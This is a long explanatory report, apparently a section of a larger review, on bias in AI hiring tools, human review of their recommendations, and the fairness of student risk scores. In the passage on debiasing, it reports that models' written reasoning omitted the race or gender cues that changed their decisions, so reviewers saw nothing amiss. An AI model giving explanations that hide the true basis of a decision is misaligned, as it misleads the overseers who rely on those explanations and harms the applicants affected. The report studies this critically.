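*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied both the job advert and the candidate. Six small open-weight models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a person described only by race or gender. For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One version welcomed under-represented groups and promised fair evaluation, while the other asked for polish and a "seamless cultural fit". Each figure below is the average of 120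 ratings.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Black candidates' ratings fell most when the advert's wording changed, but White candidates had the lowest average rating with both adverts. These averages combine models that favoured different groups. Google's Gemma 3 rated non-White candidates up to 2.03 points higher than White candidates with inclusive adverts, while Mistral rated them 1.27 points lower with "cultural fit" adverts.

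In the gender comparison, the job adverts used either words such as "competitive" and "decisive" or words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". With the competitive wording, women averaged 6.72, only 0.13 points below men's 6.85. With the collaborative wording, women averaged 7.53, which was 0.42 points above men's 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless describe this as a penalty for women.

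The gaps by race are much larger than those in An and colleagues' study, probably because the models were given only a label and an advert. Concrete details about a student shrank most such gaps in Adamczyk and colleagues' test of school counselling. The task is also closer to a job board choosing which vacancies to show someone than to an employer screening applications.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

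Studies reach different results partly because they test different models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to offer a phone interview to each applicant in 24,024 pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It said yes to only the White applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs. In the other 94% of pairs, the name did not change its answer. The 13 later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of them also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

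Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected an old bias and then came closer to neutral. But a single model is weak evidence about 2023, and findings on GPT-3.5 conflict. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 points, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, on real applications with altered names and pronouns, and also found moderately higher ratings for women.

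The findings may conflict because An and colleagues asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons between names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

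Bias also depends on the job. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that effects varied by platform, type of résumé and combination of race and gender. Some studies signal race with a name and others state it outright, and Choukhmane and colleagues warned that models may respond to one but not the other. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of a different model and prompt, and has to test its own tool on its own vacancies.

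Results for age are more consistent. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between two applicants in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year. All ten models chose that applicant less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, when the year implied an age of 45 to 58 instead of 22 to 35. Some of this gap may not be prejudice, because the older applicant had the same work history as the younger one, which could look thin for someone 25 years out of college. Audits that vary only race and gender do not detect this gap.

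### Models prefer résumés they wrote themselves

Many applicants now use an LLM to write a résumé that an employer's LLM will read. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the two are the same model. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of ordinary length. The same model then saw the original and new summaries in random order and chose the stronger one, without seeing a job description or the rest of the résumé.

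The measure of bias is the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(model chooses its own summary) − P(model chooses the human's summary)

A bias of zero means the model chooses its own summary and the human's equally often. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means it chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the human's 9%.

An LLM might simply write better summaries, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. First, they used a regression that compared the summaries within each pair and adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five large models still showed a bias of 67 to 82% after this adjustment. The bias was 28% for Mistral 7B and about 12% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama showed none.

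Second, 18 people judged pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when the human judges preferred the original. The word counts and tone scores in the first check can't fully capture whether a summary is persuasive, and in the second, only three people, recruited online, judged each combination of writers.

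The term "self-preference" only partly fits these results. When both summaries came from LLMs, the preferences were much weaker. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5%, but GPT-4o leaned towards DeepSeek's over its own. Much of the bias against human writing therefore looks like a preference for LLM prose in general. If so, applicants gain more from using any major LLM than from guessing which one the employer uses.

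To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each of 30 runs per occupation, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, taking roughly 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, when an unbiased model would give them two on average. The gap was widest in sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. An applicant who writes without help, or can't afford a good tool, would lose interviews to equally qualified people. The size of that loss depends on how many rivals use an LLM, and in the simulation half of the résumés had summaries written by one.

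Instructing the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced the bias. So did taking a majority vote among the large model and two small ones that had little or no self-preference.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but two weak models can outvote a strong one, and a fall in bias doesn't show that the panel picks good candidates. The test also included no job description, so it is unclear how much either remedy would help when a model can compare a summary with the job's requirements.

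### When many employers use the same model

A flawed screening tool harms an applicant less if the next employer's tool has different flaws. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the opposite extreme, in which every company runs the same system with the same criteria, so each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. A few vendors supply many large employers. One of them, Workday, faces a discrimination lawsuit over its screening software.

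Bommasani and colleagues measured the effect in real decisions on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against several applications.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

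Some of the excess may be justified, since a person can be a poor fit for several similar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues respond to this by citing Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which rejections by different firms looked independent. But the résumés in that experiment were fictitious and meant to be equally appealing, so they lacked the differences in ability that lead employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably overstates the vendor's effect.

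In a more informative simulation, the researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The same data show how a vendor's overall figures can hide unfair outcomes. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. These failures occurred even though the games contained no names and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

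LLMs from different companies may also reject the same people. Bone and colleagues tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Random 50/50 choices would have produced about 1%. Most of the rise came from closer agreement about skills and experience, which employers would welcome, but the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from a different vendor may add less variety than an employer expects.

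*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that more people would be out of work if employers shared a hiring model. Once the first employer has hired its favourite applicant, the next chooses from those who remain, so the same number of vacancies get filled. A shared model may change who is unemployed without changing the total. This is a good argument about the total, but the people the model ranks lowest still lose out each time, possibly because the model is biased against them.

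### Can developers or employers remove the bias?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of principles. When the prompt contained little more than a résumé and a yes-or-no question, the instructions brought racial and gender gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The racial gaps all favoured Black applicants, and the gender gaps favoured women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description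 made little difference.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, so a recruiter reading it would have found nothing wrong.

An and colleagues tested realistic job descriptions better, because they added full adverts from the job site Indeed to the prompt. GPT-3.5's biases persisted whether or not the advert included an equal-opportunity statement. Such a statement is weaker than a direct instruction, but neither prevented bias in a realistic setting.

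Hiding names removes the most obvious signal of an applicant's race, but other details, such as colleges, can still suggest it. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. When the prompt included company details, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. An employer could hide colleges too, but it may have good reason to consider them.

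The third approach edits the model's internal representation of race and gender. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They also found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along it. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with:

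v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If Black applicants average 4 along this direction and White applicants average 2, the researchers would set every applicant's value to 3 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They did the same for gender.

In four open-weight models, this editing cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked with company details and selective hiring, and also when the applicant's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Editing is the only one of the three remedies that still worked with the added context, but most of the scenarios had no detailed job description, so its performance with one is unknown. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a closed model doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender, so an employer that copied their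 method would still need a separate remedy for the bias against older applicants.

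## Does human review correct a biased screening tool?

Employers who screen applicants with AI often say that a person makes the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Human review protects applicants from a biased tool only if the reviewer notices when a recommendation is wrong and is free to depart from it. The ICO found that many UK tools made decisions with no real human involvement, so reviewers may not have that freedom. Biased recommendations are also difficult to notice because they usually look reasonable. If a tool puts one qualified applicant ahead of another, the reviewer cannot tell from that single choice whether race played a part.

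### When the recommendations favour one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 US adults recruited online screened applicants for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half low paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had experience in a different kind of work. Names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled each man's race.

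Each participant did the task four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations to control the bias. The moderate version matched the rate at which three real language models preferred White candidates, or reversed that preference. The severe version recommended only White men or only non-White men.

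Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to pick either two White men and one other man, or the reverse. The measure is how often White men were the majority:

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White men | Participants did, well-paid jobs | Participants did, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
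| Moderate bias against White men | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants who had no AI or a neutral AI showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. They resisted only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly. The widely quoted 90% figure comes from the severe-bias condition in well-paid jobs.

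Suppose three men are shortlisted for interviews from a pool of two White and two non-White men. If 75% of shortlists contain two White men and the rest contain one, each White candidate has an 88% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate has a 63% chance. The ratio of the non-White to the White selection rate is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold. If 90% of shortlists contain two White men, the ratio falls to 0.58.

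Participants with a low opinion of the tool were still influenced by it. Those who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White men for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-White men. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised the bias only when it was familiar. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices.

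The qualified candidates were equally strong, so following the AI did not make a shortlist any worse. The result is therefore strong evidence that recommendations decide the choice between similar candidates, but not that reviewers would pass over a clearly better one. Some participants also carelessly picked the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended, in 15% of the original trials. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials.

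Few participants were professional recruiters, but hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results. Experience may not help much in practice either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. This test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate race with status, and some employers use it in bias training. The University of Washington reported that taking the test reduced bias by 13%. In the paper, that figure describes a trend toward less stereotypical choices, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies a larger trial, but not yet relying on the training.

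### Recruiters on a Danish job platform

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, as they filled real vacancies. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, an AI recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, and recruiters skipped the list for 37% of them.

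Kaya and Bogers compared selection rates, dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. For AI alone, they assumed that Jobindex would automatically contact the same number of candidates as the recruiter had, starting from the top of the recommender's ranking.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance compared with men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
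| Recruiters alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the AI list, all candidates | 0.85 |
| – from the AI list | 0.79 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters working alone produced a more balanced group than the AI did. The ratio was 0.69 both among the CVs that appeared on their screens and among those they opened, and it rose to 0.81 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to deliberation. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign some recruiters more time, and some may have been trying to balance their lists. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, so those recruiters would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV.

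Recruiters using the AI list had the best ratio, but their lead over recruiters alone was only 0.04. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the lead for the later searches.) Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's top candidates were more balanced on the jobs where recruiters used the list, at 0.71 compared with roughly 0.68 on the others, judging from the published averages. Differences between the jobs could therefore explain much of the lead. There is better evidence that recruiters improved on the AI list, because that comparison uses the same jobs. The ratio rose from 0.71 for the AI's top candidates to 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the list.

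A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, because the main figures compare all the women and men with CVs online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. A vacancy for an electrician will lower the ratio because most electricians are men. But when Kaya and Bogers compared only CVs within the same job category, women were still less likely to be contacted in 85% of categories. Among electricians, the ratio was 0.59. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, though Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired.

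### Why the two studies can both be right

Wilson and colleagues' participants passed the bias on, while Jobindex's recruiters reduced it. One reason is that the recruiters could also search for candidates themselves, and their searches produced more balanced results than the AI list. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people. The participants in the experiment had four minutes to review five résumés and couldn't look for other candidates.

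The starting points also differed. Participants chose White and non-White men equally often without AI, so a biased tool could only make their choices less even. Jobindex's recruiters contacted proportionally fewer women when they worked alone, which left room for improvement. Finally, the résumés in the experiment made race obvious, while Jobindex hid gender.

Even at Jobindex, some of the AI's imbalance remained after review. The candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list were a less balanced group than those they found themselves. Where recruiters only approve or reject names on an AI shortlist, the results are therefore likely to be closer to those of the experiment.

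### Does AI help employers choose better candidates?

An employer could avoid a tool's bias by not using the tool, so the case for keeping it and adding human review depends on whether AI improves selection. The best evidence on this comes from AI interviews, which give recruiters new information instead of another score for the same résumé.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at the recruitment platform micro1, with which two of the four authors are affiliated. micro1's AI system interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates their skills and writes a report for the recruiter. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Recruiters saw the reports for a random half of them, and only a résumé and an automated résumé score for the other half. The recruiters chose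 140 finalists, of whom 108 attended interviews with hiring managers who didn't know which group each finalist came from. If the 32 absentees are counted as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the reports passed, compared with 29% of the others, a gap of 17.5 percentage points.

The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to either the usual process or one that invited them to an AI interview first. Each process produced 35 finalists, and the pass rate among them was 54% in the process with AI interviews and 34% in the usual one. The gains in both experiments are large but uncertain because there were so few finalists. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points in the first experiment and includes zero in the second.

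The interviews seem to have helped by testing claims that a résumé can't prove. In the second experiment, 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications. Aka and colleagues had no data on performance at work, and passing a final interview doesn't mean that an applicant will do the job well.

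Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, followed applicants into their jobs. They worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter made the hiring decision in every case, using the interview and a standardised test. These are the results for the two groups without a choice:

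| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers were 12% higher in the AI group than in the human group, job starts were 18% higher and one-month retention was 17% higher. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted higher offer rates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed a month after starting. If the recruiters had simply become more lenient, the AI group's share should have been lower. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

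The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the human interviews. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview. But in the human-interview group, recruiters assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, so part of the gain may come from having someone other than the interviewer assess the candidate. The jobs were entry-level, and one month is a short time over which to measure retention. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

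There is less evidence on differences between groups. In a survey of applicants, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and it measured their impressions, not whether women and men with the same ability got the same number of offers. Neither set of experiments tested whether the AI assessed every group equally well. For example, if speech recognition made more errors with one accent, recruiters would get worse transcripts for applicants with that accent.

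AI interviews can also change who applies. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, 75% of invited applicants did not complete the interview, and women were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Avery, Ip and colleagues found a stronger effect in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview with AI assessment cut the number who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. Reviewers can't correct for this because applicants who drop out never reach the shortlist.

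### Conditions for effective review

Reviewers need enough time to form their own opinion. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to match the pace of real screening. At that speed, reading the 2,404 applications that the average position received in Bommasani and colleagues' data would take about 40 hours. An employer that buys a tool to save that time will probably ask recruiters to check only the top of the list, so nobody will catch wrongful rejections. Recruiters could guard against these by also reading a random sample of the rejected applications, which would take less time than reading them all.

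AI interviews don't remove the need for review time either. Recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Reviewers also need to use the time they have. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI tool, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

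Reviewers also need information that the score doesn't contain. Recruiters who saw micro1's interview reports chose finalists whose résumé scores averaged 5.6 points lower but who had demonstrated better skills, and more of these finalists passed. The reports gave recruiters a good reason to depart from the score, but overruling a tool without one can make hiring worse. Aka and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who overrode job test results hired people who left sooner. The screening model's own explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence because, as Karvonen and Marks found, it can leave out the bias behind a decision.

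Having reviewers judge candidates before they see the AI's recommendation is promising, but the evidence comes mainly from other fields, such as the experiment on healthier meals. Neither hiring study tested it. Wilson and colleagues' participants always started with a round without AI but did not judge the same candidates again with recommendations, and Jobindex's recruiters saw the AI list before they searched. Judging first would probably weaken the AI's influence without removing it, since savers in the Korean pension experiment chose their own portfolios first and still moved about 40% of the way towards the recommendation. Reviewers' own biases would also remain, such as the imbalance found when Jobindex recruiters worked alone.

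Even a careful reviewer will struggle to notice a moderate bias. Suppose a tool favours White men in 74% of its shortlists. Someone who reviews five shortlists has a 61% chance of seeing at least four that favour White men, compared with a 19% chance if the tool were unbiased. Over 100 shortlists, an unbiased tool would almost never favour White men 74 times. The employer therefore needs to combine the results from all its reviewers and compare selection rates by group, both for the tool's recommendations and for the final decisions. If the two sets of rates are nearly the same, human review is not correcting the tool's bias.

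## Are predictions about borrowers and students fair, and do they help?

Schools eventually learn whether each student graduated, and lenders learn whether each borrower they approved repaid. Researchers can therefore compare predictions with these outcomes and see whether errors are more common for one group.

### From past records to a decision

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated how likely each public middle school student was to finish high school on time. The state ran it from 2012 to 2023 (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Each year, the state education department trained new models on five earlier cohorts whose graduation results it already had (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023). The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14), for example,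 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. It used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, race, gender and family income.

The department turned each probability into a label using a threshold of 0.785 and a margin of about 0.03. Students were labelled high risk if their estimate was below the threshold by more than the margin, low risk if it was above the threshold by more than the margin, and moderate risk otherwise. A student with an estimate of 0.75 was labelled high risk and one with 0.76 moderate risk, though their prospects were almost identical. The department had picked the threshold to keep the categories a suitable size. About 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk. High school counsellors used the labels to decide which new students needed attention first.

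Lenders estimate the chance of default in much the same way, but they can use that estimate to set the interest rate as well as to approve or reject the loan.

### Equally reliable flags, unequal false alarms

Suppose a warning system covers 1,000 students in group A, of whom 30% will drop out, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 10% will. In each group, it flags 60% of the students who will drop out, and 60% of the students it flags do drop out.

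| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will drop out | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, and drop out | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged, but graduate | 120 | 40 |
| All who graduate | 700 | 900 |
| False-alarm rate | 120/700 = 17.1% | 40/900 = 4.4% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a student who would have graduated is almost four times as likely to get one in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

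false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the group's dropout rate, PPV is the share of flagged students who drop out, and the miss rate is the share of dropouts the system fails to flag. In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 for both groups. The false-alarm rates differ only because p/(1 − p) is 0.43 in A and 0.11 in B.

The school could equalise the false-alarm rates, but only by making the system worse in another respect. If A's rate were cut to 4.4% and 60% of A's flags were still right, the system would catch only about 16% of A's dropouts. If B's rate were raised to 17.1% and the system still caught 60% of B's dropouts, it would also flag 154 B students who go on to graduate, and only 28% of B's flags would be right.

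Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

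The conflict doesn't depend on the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. One of their conditions is calibration, which requires that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. They also require that people who will have the outcome get the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people who won't have it get the same average score, x. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

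p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Since p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, they can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score is never wrong.

### Penalties and offers of help

Which demand matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If a flag leads to a penalty, such as a refused loan or an investigation, false alarms harm people who would have done well, so there is a strong case for equal false-alarm rates. If it leads to tutoring, a false alarm does less harm than missing a student who needs help, so it matters more that the system catches the same share of dropouts in each group. The system in the example does this, so it would be a fairer way to choose students for tutoring than for disciplinary checks. For a lender that sets interest rates by risk, calibration matters most, because borrowers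 will pay too much if the score overstates their risk.

Some schemes use scores about students to impose penalties. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) sets out the formula for a risk profile that picked out students for suspected misuse of a college grant. The profile added points for a student's age and distance from their parents' home, then multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and by 1.0 for higher professional education. A score of 80 or more put a student in the top risk category. A student with 70 points would therefore score 84 and be in the top category if they were on one of the lowest-level vocational courses, but would score only 70 in higher professional education.

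Offering help to the wrong students can also do harm when there isn't enough for everyone. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a fictional college adviser with a list of 40 students at risk. One of them, the first in her family to attend college, is managing well, but she takes up a scarce appointment and may read being listed as a judgment that she doesn't belong. A struggling international student is not on the list, because most international students in the historical data completed their courses. Adjusting such a system for fairness moves some students onto the list and others off it.

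Calibrated scores can still lead to unfair outcomes. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. If a college helps only the students with the highest risk scores, it will probably help too few students from those groups.

### False alarms and rankings in Wisconsin

DEWS ranked students fairly accurately. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, DEWS rated the second as higher risk 80% of the time. Even so, most students labeled high-risk graduated on time, so anyone who read the label as a forecast of failure would usually have been wrong.

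In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup that he had obtained an internal state analysis of the dropout risk system. According to the analysis, the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, later used the case to argue that civil rights laws were failing to protect students (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*).

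Some gap in false-alarm rates was almost inevitable because graduation rates differed. In 2019–20, about 94% of White students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. By Chouldechova's formula, a system with equally reliable flags and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false-alarm rate about five times as high for Black students. Even so, a false alarm can harm a Black student who was on course to graduate if it leads teachers to expect less.

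Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. A low score means high risk, so a school that helped students in order of predicted risk would reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to need help. This is compatible with Feathers's figure, which is about false alarms rather than students at equal risk. Non-White students could therefore get more false alarms and still wait longer for help.

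### Did the warnings raise graduation rates?

To test whether a high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of the cutoff. These students' estimates differed by no more than 0.02, so which label they got was largely luck, and any jump in graduation at the cutoff probably came from the label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
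|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so about 7,150 would have had a high-risk label. If the 4.8-point increase applied to all of them, about 340 more would graduate on time each year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The comparison also can't measure any benefit that students received whichever label they had, such as a counsellor paying more attention to everyone on the list.

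Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. In a US Department of Education trial covering 73 schools and about 38,000 students, roughly half of the schools introduced an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no effect on other outcomes such as suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) is more positive about the same trial and says that such systems can also reduce course failure. Neither account reports an effect on graduation, but one year would have been too short to show one for most students.

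### What can a score do without money for help?

A label can't help a student unless the school has support to offer. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts regularly logged in to see the scores, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state did not tell schools how to act on them or systematically record what schools did. The state therefore couldn't tell whether a weak result came from the wrong kind of help or from no help.

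Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores weren't needed to direct help. They trained one model on everything known about each student, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, spending and local incomes. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those identified by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those identified by the school-based model. They conclude that a programme that raises each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

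That conclusion depends on how the help works. In a group of 1,000, the full model would identify 390 students who won't graduate on time, and the school-based model would identify 320. If a programme instead prevents a fixed share of dropouts, the number of extra graduates would be about 22% higher with the full model's list. The school-based model also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

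The case for funding whole schools is still strong in Wisconsin, where five high schools accounted for 10% of all students who left without a diploma. Smaller classes and better facilities help everyone in a school, and they don't require anyone to label individual students. A school that already has a tutor with ten free places still has to choose which students get them, but its own attendance and grade records may be enough for that.

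### Machine learning and mortgage lending

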